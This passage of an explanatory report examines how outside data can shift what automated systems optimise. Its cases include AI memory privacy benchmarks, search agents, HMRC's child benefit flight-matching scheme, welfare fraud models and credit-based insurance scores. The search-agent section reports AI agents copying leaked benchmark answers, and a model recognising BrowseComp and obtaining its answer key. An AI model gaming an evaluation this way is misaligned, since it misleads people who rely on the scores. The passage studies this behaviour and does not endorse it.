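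CIMemories is limited as a benchmark because its people are synthetic and each test is a single message written without tools. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used PersistBench for its main experiments instead, because many CIMemories facts make sense only alongside others and much of the released dataset lacks labels. Training can also reduce a model's violation rate. In *It Takes Two* (2026), extra training kept a small model's rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it.

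*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests workplace agents on 265 scenarios in which a fixed rule determines the right decision, such as whether a hospital should discharge a patient. Each scenario mixes facts that the rule uses with tempting facts that should not count and unrelated personal facts. Agents passed on inappropriate facts more often when those facts looked relevant to the task. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's appropriateness labels in 86.5% of cases, so people also disagree about some of these facts. The researchers measured these violations while the agents were gathering information, and an agent that gathers a tempting fact may still make the right decision.

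Assistants can also add to their data about users by guessing. In a pilot with two invented users, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about each user and tracked what the models stored over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano ended with 15. Two users are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pilot shows that checking only what users have told an assistant could miss most of what it has stored about them.

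### Training that weakens privacy

Developers often *fine-tune* models, which means training them further on examples of a particular job, and this can change an assistant's behaviour even if its memory stays the same. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling and finding documents. They wrote two equally effective responses to each request. In the "helpful" version, the assistant looked through emails and files and used whatever it judged relevant, while in the control version it asked for permission first. The helpful examples contained no privacy violations, because an office assistant in that role could properly use the information.

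The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios about sharing information, the models trained on helpful examples lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy. On CIMemories they lost 15%. The control models lost less than 1.5%, so the losses came from learning to use information without asking rather than from fine-tuning itself.

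Ordinary datasets had a smaller effect. Training on emotionally supportive conversations reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% to 24%, and training on customer support conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%. Training on mathematics problems barely reduced it. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added irrelevant personal details about users to the supportive conversations. This comparison is close to a direct test of outside data because only the added details differed.

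Models trained on the supportive and customer support conversations did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, and their results on a safety test changed by at most 2%. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that behaviour changed in a way nobody had asked for (the third and fourth parts of the test). The evidence on the second part is weaker, because stable results on general tests do not show that the models got better at the job they were trained for.

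### Search agents that find the answers

Web search gives the clearest laboratory case of outside information raising a score. Researchers test AI systems with *benchmarks*, sets of questions with known answers. Many of these answers are online, so an agent that can search the web may find and copy them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) named this problem and reported it on three widely used benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, agents found the answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

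In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without web search. The last column below comes from their counts of questions for which the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

| Question set | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
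|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89% | 91% | 3% |
| MedMCQA | 72% | 87% | 24% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92% | 95% | 8% |
| MedXpertQA | 28% | 41% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| Medbullets | 73% | 76% | 3% |

Finding a leaked answer had a strong effect on the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the researchers counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong. In one example, the agent abandoned its own reasoning and adopted an answer it found on a homework website.

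But leaked answers explain only a small part of the improvement from search. Accuracy on MedXpertQA rose by 12 percentage points, although the agent found leaked answers to only 1% of the questions. With the leaked questions removed from MedMCQA, accuracy is still about 85% with search, compared with 72% without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the score inflation on Humanity's Last Exam at up to 4%, but that looks too high for copying alone. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by two points at most. However, their detector missed about one in six leaks when they checked it by hand on Medbullets.

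An agent can also find many answers and gain little from them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also gained little on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model recognised the test and obtained its answers. Anthropic later flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways and ran them again with the leaks removed. The agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

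If the stated goal is to measure reasoning, copied answers meet all four parts of the test. The answers came from outside the exam, accuracy rose, the agent's responses followed what it had retrieved, and the testers had allowed web search but had not decided to provide the answers. If the goal is to answer medical questions correctly, copying a correct answer achieves it. Copying harms people who use the score to predict how an agent will do on questions that nobody has answered online.

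Search benchmarks can have the opposite problem, when agents already know the answers they are supposed to look up. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Without search, every agent tested answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, which suggests that on BrowseComp they had often used search to confirm what they remembered. The new questions also leave out events that were widely known around the world, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions.

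### From the laboratory to deployed systems

None of these experiments can show how often objective creep happens in products, because that depends on how often real users' memories and questions combine badly. Companies hold the records needed to measure this. Products also add their own instructions, filters and ways of choosing which memories a model sees, so a model may behave differently in a product than in a benchmark. Researchers have started to test products directly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), for example, audits memory-related privacy risks in commercial agents.

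Simulated users are also a poor guide to how people react over time. A real person who gets bad advice may complain, stop using the assistant or learn to distrust it, and any of these could change the ratings it receives. On the other hand, laboratory experiments can miss harm that is hard to see in the text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that private information can affect a model's answers even when the answers never mention it, so a judge who only reads them will miss some of its influence.

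The fourth part of the test is the hardest to study in a laboratory. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose rewards that differed from the true goal, and Williams and colleagues designed users to reward bad advice. Their experiments show that harmful behaviour can develop without anyone programming it, but not whether a company's staff would notice such a change in their own product, or what they would do about it if the product's ratings were going up.

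## Audits and investigations of public systems

Auditors can read a department's internal papers and ask its staff who decided what, so they can answer questions that laboratory researchers cannot. In June 2026 the UK's National Audit Office published a report on how tax officials used airline records to look for people wrongly claiming Child Benefit.

### Child Benefit and flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. HMRC knew that its existing checks missed many of these families. It asked to use the passenger details that airlines must send to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before each international flight.

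According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC piloted the use of this data in 2024. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 whose flight records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of them after basic checks, for example because the claimant was a government employee posted abroad. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimants still worked in the UK, and dropped another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments immediately and asked for proof that they lived in the UK.

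It found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It projected that a wider programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3 from such work.

The scheme used data matching, not a learned model. The Home Office applied a fixed rule to two sets of records, and the software did not learn from the results of earlier enquiries. It therefore could not change in the way the hospital's cost model did, which came to favour people with good access to care because training rewarded it for predicting their costs. HMRC also told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. If the scheme selected the wrong people, the cause had to be the records, the rule or how HMRC used them.

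Three things changed before HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. A workshop of operational and policy staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. The same workshop approved a new form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), with 73 questions instead of 14. The Home Office's search also covered the previous five years of flights instead of the previous 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

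By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. One of them had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, part of a series by The Detail, an investigative news site that helped to expose the problem. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, which restored 5,327 payments, and let other claimants confirm by telephone that they were eligible. HMRC estimates that this first rollout saved £60 million. It had assumed £128 million for the first year, but completed fewer enquiries than planned and found fewer ineligible claims.

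### How many families were wrongly suspended

The National Audit Office's counts, as of April 2026, show why the published percentages disagree. The last row is calculated from those counts.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
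| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Ineligible, as a share of cases left after the payroll check | 61% | 49% |

HMRC's figure of 61% for the pilot is a share of *enquiries opened*, which excludes the 527 people whom the payroll check had already removed. In the first rollout, HMRC checked payroll records only after opening an enquiry, so its enquiries included people whom the pilot would have screened out. The National Audit Office therefore compared the two stages using *matches investigated*, which includes the payroll cases in both. On that basis, the share confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the first rollout.

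Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain this fall, because the comparison includes the people removed by that check either way. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The simpler payroll check was also more generous to claimants than the original one. The five-year search could also have contributed, since records are more likely to be missing or mistaken somewhere in a longer period. However, HMRC found that the Home Office matched about the same share of claimants as before, which is a little surprising if the longer search was producing many more false matches. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

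Published counts of the families whose payments were wrongly suspended differ. In its press summary, the National Audit Office put the number of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning at "over 8000", while The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* put it at around 13,700. The lower figure matches the 8,829 people who confirmed their eligibility in other ways and leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, who bring the total to 14,156. The Detail's figure came from HMRC's count in March, which included both groups. HMRC confirmed more people as eligible over the following months, and by late July the total was about 14,400, or 61% of the 23,700 closed cases, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

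The larger number is the better count of eligible families who lost their payments, because HMRC had suspended people in both groups. The split between the groups is less certain than the total. In January, a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The National Audit Office did not audit the data behind its later split.

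The count of *ineligible* people may include some who were eligible. HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, and some of them may have lived in the UK all along but never answered the 73-question form. The Detail reported that about 14% of the pilot's ineligible findings were later overturned on appeal. If a more difficult form caused more eligible people to give up, the scheme could look more accurate.

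The date of a count also matters, because eligible people had a reason to reply quickly and HMRC took longer to settle the other cases. In Marks's figures, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. A count at Christmas would have made the scheme look almost useless.

### Missing records or poor management

The wrong suspensions may have happened because the scheme came to detect missing return records instead of emigrants. The National Audit Office attributes them to weak governance, which it says spoiled a useful source of data.

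The best evidence for the missing records comes from Northern Ireland. Families there often fly out of Belfast and home through Dublin, then cross a land border with no passport checks, so the Home Office has no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 82 (10%) ineligible. Marks's figures imply a rate of about 40% in the rest of the UK. For the second rollout, HMRC excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. The remaining Northern Irish claimants were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere, as one would expect if the missing returns had caused most of the difference.

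HMRC could have foreseen this from the pilot. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* revealed that the Home Office had flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left the country.

But the Irish border explains only a small part of the problem, because claimants in Northern Ireland made up about 5% of the eligible people whom HMRC suspended. Elsewhere, some people cancelled their trips. Others flew out and came home by train or ferry, which the first rollout missed because it used only flight data. Some records were wrong or belonged to somebody else. The Home Office does not collect border control data when people leave the UK. It has data on people entering, but not in the systems it uses to share data with other departments, so HMRC had to rely mainly on passenger lists. Nobody has published how many families each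 of these faults affected.

The evidence of bad governance is also strong. HMRC put no single senior official in charge of the scheme. Its internal auditors found that staff had removed the payroll check without formally assessing the risks, and nobody asked HMRC's customer service specialists to review the letters. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but set no targets for how it treated claimants. It realised in mid-October that something was wrong, mainly because so many people were telephoning.

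An outside board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell it about the planned changes. The Home Office was still sending HMRC the same type of information as in the pilot, now covering five years of flights, but HMRC was handling the matches differently. This illustrates why Nissenbaum's collaborator had proposed adding *use* to her list of things to check about a flow of data.

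Poor governance explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, it might have spared the 5,327 people whom the later check cleared, but the other 8,829 would probably still have lost their payments. Even in the well-run pilot, 46% of the people matched were eligible, and the payroll check caught only 27% of them. The check could not help people who were self-employed or out of work. HMRC's policy, as in the pilot, was to suspend payments before making enquiries, so people who were wrongly matched lost income.

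The National Audit Office did not assess how complete or accurate the travel data were, so it could show that HMRC had managed the data badly but could not rule out the data themselves as a cause. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the data. The Home Office has not been able to publish figures from its exit checks since 2020, and gaps in its data affect its own attempts to identify people who have overstayed their visas.

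The second rollout, which began in March 2026, is a partial test. HMRC put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail records, and stopped suspending payments before claimants had a chance to reply. Marks reported that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But these percentages are not directly comparable, because the new enquiries exclude people whom the payroll check has already removed. Without the payroll cases, the first rollout's rate was also about half. So there is no sign yet that the better travel records have improved the selection. The rate may still rise, because ineligible cases take longer to close and HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries.

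The scheme used outside data, but it meets only part of the test for objective creep. The pilot's 61% was better than the rate for HMRC's other enquiries, but those also cover other problems, such as teenagers who have left school, so they do not show how the same check would have performed without the flight data. The rollout then did worse on HMRC's own measure. In Northern Ireland, the scheme mostly selected people whose return journeys the Home Office had missed, which departed from the stated goal. Nobody chose that result, but HMRC knew it was possible. The Detail obtained an internal assessment in which officials described the risk of wrong flags as "remote" and "tolerable".

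HMRC may soon make one of the accidental changes deliberately, by searching a longer period of travel records. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC is discussing with the Home Office how to limit the shortfall. This longer search is one proposal, with safeguards such as excluding people who were absent before they claimed.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

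Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool that learns from past cases. When somebody calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a worker must decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the tool has given the worker a score from 1 to 20 showing how the family ranks, but the worker still makes the decision with a supervisor.

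The tool's developers described its design in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017). The county had spent years linking its records in one data warehouse, so the model could use a family's history with child welfare services as well as records from jails, juvenile probation, mental health services and addiction treatment. The first version also used public benefits records and predicted two outcomes: whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years of an investigation, and whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. A later version predicted only removal.

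A child's removal from the home is a proxy for serious harm. It depends on what happens to the child, but also on what officials notice and how they and the courts respond. A record of addiction treatment could help predict removal because addiction can endanger a child, or because agencies are more likely to notice a family they already know. The difference matters because the stated goal is to find children at risk, but the model's accuracy at predicting removals cannot show which explanation applies.

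In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool wrongly treats poverty as bad parenting. About a quarter of the first version's variables measured the use of programmes for people on low incomes. The county's records include poorer parents who get therapy or rehabilitation from a public clinic, but not wealthier parents who pay for the same help privately. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) also objected to variables that record whether someone has *ever* been in jail or used certain services, because a family cannot remove them.

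The developers found evidence that the scores reflect danger to children. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (2020), Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with hospital records, which they had not used as the model's label. Children with high scores were treated in hospital for injuries more often than children with low scores, but did not have higher rates of cancer, which abuse does not cause. This is much better evidence than accuracy at predicting removals, because a hospital injury does not depend on a caseworker's decision in the same way. But it applies to the score as a whole, which could track injuries well and still rate some families too highly because they use public services.

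Researchers have also disagreed about the tool's effect on racial disparities, partly because they have compared it with different things. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Workers who could overrule the score reduced the gap to 9 points. This comparison shows how workers changed the tool's results, but not whether children were better off before the county adopted it. An earlier evaluation for the county by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared decisions before and after the tool's adoption and found a moderate improvement in identifying children who needed further help.

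The tool uses outside data, but the other parts of the test are harder to apply. The county had no earlier version of the model without jail or health records, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of those records from that of the whole tool. Eubanks gives a plausible reason to think the records shift attention towards poor families, while the hospital results suggest that the scores also serve their stated purpose. The strongest reason not to call this objective creep is that the county chose its inputs and outcome openly, publishing the method and commissioning an ethical review. People who think the county chose badly are objecting to a decision that the public could read about and oppose.

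### Denmark's benefit-fraud models

Denmark's welfare authority, Udbetaling Danmark, has been much less open. *Coded Injustice* (Amnesty International, 2024) reported that the authority used up to 60 models to select people for fraud investigations. Danish law allows the authority to combine data from public registers on a large scale, including data on people's homes, movements, citizenship, place of birth and family relationships.

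One model, Really Single, is designed to identify people who claim a benefit for single people but live with a partner. Amnesty objected that it looks for unusual living arrangements, which could include multigenerational households and couples who live apart for work. Another, Model Abroad, has almost the same purpose as the British travel matching. It looks for people who may be receiving Danish benefits while living abroad, and prioritises those with medium or strong ties to countries outside the EEA.

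Ties to a country are weaker evidence that someone lives there than a recorded flight is. They may still help, because someone with family in Morocco is probably more likely to move there than someone without. But the model can give the same high priority to a person who visits a parent there for two weeks every summer. The British scheme selected people whose return journeys were missing from the records because of an accident in how the Home Office collects data, whereas somebody in Denmark chose foreign ties as a warning sign.

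Amnesty studied redacted documents and interviewed officials and benefit claimants, but the authority refused to give it full access to the models' code and data. Amnesty therefore had good evidence about the inputs and how people experienced the investigations, but much weaker evidence about error rates. It argued that the system discriminates against migrants and others, and that the system may fall under the EU's ban on social scoring. The authority rejected the comparison with social scoring and said that using citizenship did not amount to processing sensitive personal data. It has also stressed that caseworkers review the cases the models select.

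Neither argument settles whether the models detect fraud or foreign ties. A caseworker can correct a mistaken flag, but only after an innocent person has been investigated. Legal permission to use citizenship doesn't make it a good predictor of fraud. The authority could answer the question by publishing how often each model's flags lead to a confirmed error, separately for people with and without foreign ties. Equal rates would support the authority, but would not answer every objection about discrimination.

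On the available evidence, the Danish case meets only the first part of the test. Amnesty did not show that adding the registers improved the models' measured results, and it did not compare whom the models selected with and without that data. Using foreign ties was also a design choice, which counts against objective creep even if the authority never explained it to the public.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

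Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by using very little data. A Dutch court had struck down SyRI, a national system that linked government databases to detect fraud, and the city wanted to show that a welfare model could be fair. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) followed the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

The model, called Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and selected some for further investigation. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. They left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid close substitutes such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score.

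The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference in tests. But when the city ran a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

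Smart Check was not a case of objective creep, since its developers had deliberately kept outside data to a minimum and its performance did not improve. It is a useful comparison because the model's errors still moved from one group to another. If the city had bought credit records just before the pilot, many people would probably have blamed those records for the change. A shift in whom a model selects is therefore weak evidence that a new dataset caused the shift, unless somebody also tests the model without that dataset.

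Amsterdam never tested a version with many more than fifteen inputs, so the result doesn't show that fifteen were too few. The labels from old investigations may have been a bigger problem than the inputs. But the city had decided in advance to compare the model with its caseworkers and to check for errors by group, so it learned that the model was failing before using it across the whole welfare system.

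### What an audit can establish about cause

Audits are most useful for finding out who decided something. Without internal papers and interviews, outsiders would not know that an HMRC workshop had moved the payroll check, or that nobody had planned the five-year search. Statistics on suspended payments could not have shown this, because they would have been the same if a minister had ordered both changes.

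Audits are usually much worse at separating the effects of changes that happened together. Without sending any more letters, HMRC could use its existing data to apply the 12-month limit to the 23,794 old cases, then add the ferry and rail records, and count how many eligible and ineligible people each step would have removed. The results would still depend on HMRC's imperfect record of who was ineligible, but they would show how much each change improved the selection.

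Rerunning old cases cannot show whom the scheme missed, because HMRC investigated only people the Home Office had flagged. A family that emigrated by ferry may never have appeared in the flight data. To estimate how many such families there are, HMRC would have to check a random sample of unflagged claimants, which would cost money and trouble many people who had done nothing wrong. The Danish authority and Allegheny County have a similar problem, since they learn much less about the people they decide not to investigate.

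HMRC made seven main changes to its process for the second rollout. It opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first, which gave it time to check each case closely and to telephone claimants. However, it introduced most of the changes together, so if the results improve, HMRC will not know which changes to keep. It could have varied one change at a time, for instance by using the ferry and rail records for half of the new matches.

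## Statistical studies of scores in health care, insurance and lending

Unlike HMRC with its travel data, researchers can sometimes get records for everyone a system scores, including the people it does not select. If those records contain a separate measure of the stated goal, researchers can check whom the system should have selected.

### Health costs and health needs

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) had such records for the algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Its scores helped to select high-risk patients for a programme of extra support. The system automatically put forward the top 3% of patients and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

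The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Among patients with the median score, actual spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, a gap of about 3%.

To measure need without using the bills, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic illnesses and looked at test results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. At the same score, Black patients were sicker on all of these measures. Their average blood sugar reading was higher by an amount that other research links to a 30% difference in death rates. These measures undercount illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because they get fewer diagnoses and tests. If the undercount was larger for Black patients, the real gap in health was wider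 than the researchers found.

The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They swapped the white patient who had only just qualified with the Black patient who had only just missed out if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

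They then trained three new models on the same inputs, using a different label for each model, and tested them on patients who were not in the training data. For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Label the model learned | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
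|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. The selected patients also accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which is a disadvantage for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, but programmes like this one mostly work by preventing health crises, and they can increase spending on routine care. So even a hospital that cared only about money would probably do better with the avoidable-cost label than with total costs.

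Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then changed the label to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the inputs the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

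All the inputs came from health insurance claims, so the study does not show the effect of adding outside data. A hospital could test this by keeping the cost label and adding credit records or postcodes. It could then use the same health measures to check whether healthier patients moved to the top of the list as the cost predictions improved.

A health programme can also deliberately select patients by predicted cost. Each month, a trial at UCLA, described in MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. It contacts a random half about enrolling and puts the others on a waiting list for 10 months. Comparing the two groups should show the programme's effect on patients with high predicted costs, which can't be learned from the predictions alone. The trial can't show whether sicker patients with lower predicted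 costs would have benefited more, because they are not eligible.

### Missed appointments and overbooking

A clinic that predicts missed appointments can respond by booking two patients into one slot. If each has a 40% chance of staying away, independently of the other, both will turn up 36% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, both will turn up 81% of the time. The clinic therefore does best to double-book the patients who are most likely to miss their appointments. But a high-risk patient who attends has a 60% chance of having to share the slot, a risk that patients booked alone don't face.

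In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied how appointment scheduling affects waiting times, using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than its other patients. Standard scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time, regardless of which patients wait. In the clinic's data, these methods put Black patients into or just after overbooked slots more often than other patients, and Black patients waited about 30% longer.

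A 30% gap is three minutes if other patients wait ten minutes and 18 minutes if they wait an hour, so the harm depends a good deal on the clinic. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, described the result too broadly. It presented the 30% as a finding about doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities, but the figure comes from one clinic's patients.

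The proposed fix changes the scheduler's objective from minimising everybody's waiting time to minimising the waiting time of the racial group with the longest expected wait. Once the groups' expected waits are equal, shifting delay from one group to another no longer improves the result. This removed the disparity at a similar overall cost. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that did not use race, but none achieved both efficiency and fairness. A clinic that wants both would therefore have to use patients' race in its scheduling, which some patients and lawyers may object to even if the purpose is to treat people equally.

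Black patients at this clinic did miss more visits on average, so the predictions were not at fault. Better predictions might even help. If they were perfect, the clinic would double-book only patients who were going to stay away, and nobody who came would have to wait because of double-booking. Real outside data would fall well short of that. They might help the clinic recognise reliable patients in both groups, or they might mostly sharpen the difference between the groups. Samorani and colleagues compared scheduling objectives, not datasets, so their study does not show which is more likely.

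### Credit scores and car insurance

Car insurance is a clearer case of outside data. A *credit-based insurance score* summarises how a person has handled debt, based on late payments, bankruptcies, how close they are to their credit limits, how long they have had credit and how often they apply for more. American insurers have used these scores since the mid-1990s to predict how many claims a customer will make and how much those claims will cost, rather than whether the customer will pay the premium.

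The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, published *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) after Congress ordered an investigation. The Commission used policies from five firms that together had 27% of the market in 2000. The full sample contained 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The Commission divided customers into ten equal groups by score and compared what insurers had paid out on each group's claims.

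For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much per customer in the group with the lowest scores as in the group with the highest. Facts that insurers already knew, such as age and driving history, explained some of that difference, but the ratio was still 1.7 after the Commission controlled for them. So credit history added information about claims, which meets the second part of the test for objective creep.

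Nearly all of the difference came from how often people claimed. The average size of a claim hardly varied with the score, except under comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire and similar losses. The Commission suggested that people with low scores may be more likely to have their cars stolen, which leads to large claims. If so, the score helps insurers price the risk of theft, which costs them money but is unrelated to how carefully the customer drives.

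The scores predict a group's claim rate much better than they predict whether an individual will make a claim. The group with the lowest scores had 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate of the group with the highest scores. Even in the lowest-scoring group, at least 88 of every 100 cars had no collision claim that year.

#### How reliable the data were

Four of the five commissioners approved the report. The fifth, Pamela Jones Harbour, said she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to the trade news site insideARM. The insurers had supplied the policy data, which came from a larger set that industry trade associations had commissioned for an earlier study.

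The Commission checked its results against a separate database of claims. For the period covered by the insurers' own data, the two sources mostly agreed. In the following six months, the link between scores and payouts was much weaker for collision cover and somewhat weaker for property damage, but it mostly persisted for comprehensive cover. The later period matters because an insurer has to set a price before the claims happen, although six months of claims data are noisier than a year's.

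Other research makes it unlikely that a bad dataset produced the whole relationship. The Federal Trade Commission cites work by the Texas Department of Insurance, a state regulator, which also found that customers with higher scores filed fewer claims. The department used data from six large insurers and each company's own scoring model. Insurers supplied these data too, but it would be surprising if several companies' records all contained the same false pattern.

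#### Whether the scores stand in for race or income

A score may predict claims only because it is correlated with another variable that predicts them. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a model that predicts claims from the score, then adding the suspected variable. If the score was merely a proxy for that variable, it should lose its predictive power once the variable is in the model.

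The Commission ran this test for race and ethnicity. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. With controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The Commission attributed the difference to the score acting as a proxy, which accounted for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. The scores also predicted claims within each group, which they could not do if they only revealed which group a person belonged to.

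This is good evidence that the scores are not just a proxy for race. But African American drivers as a group still face higher premiums when insurers use credit scores, because they are predicted to cost more to insure, whatever the reason for the correlation.

Income is harder to test because insurers rarely record it. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, studied households that had bought both car and home insurance from the same American company. They did not have the households' incomes, so they used the median income of the census tract and the insured value of the home as substitutes. With either measure, they found that the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of claims.

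The value of a home is a better guide to a particular household's income than a neighbourhood average, so this improves on the Commission's control for income. But neither substitute would show that a retired couple in an expensive house was living on a small pension. The sample also leaves out drivers without home insurance from that company, probably including many of the poorest. The scores could still stand in for poverty among people who rent, or for something narrower than income, such as having no savings.

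#### What the scores do capture

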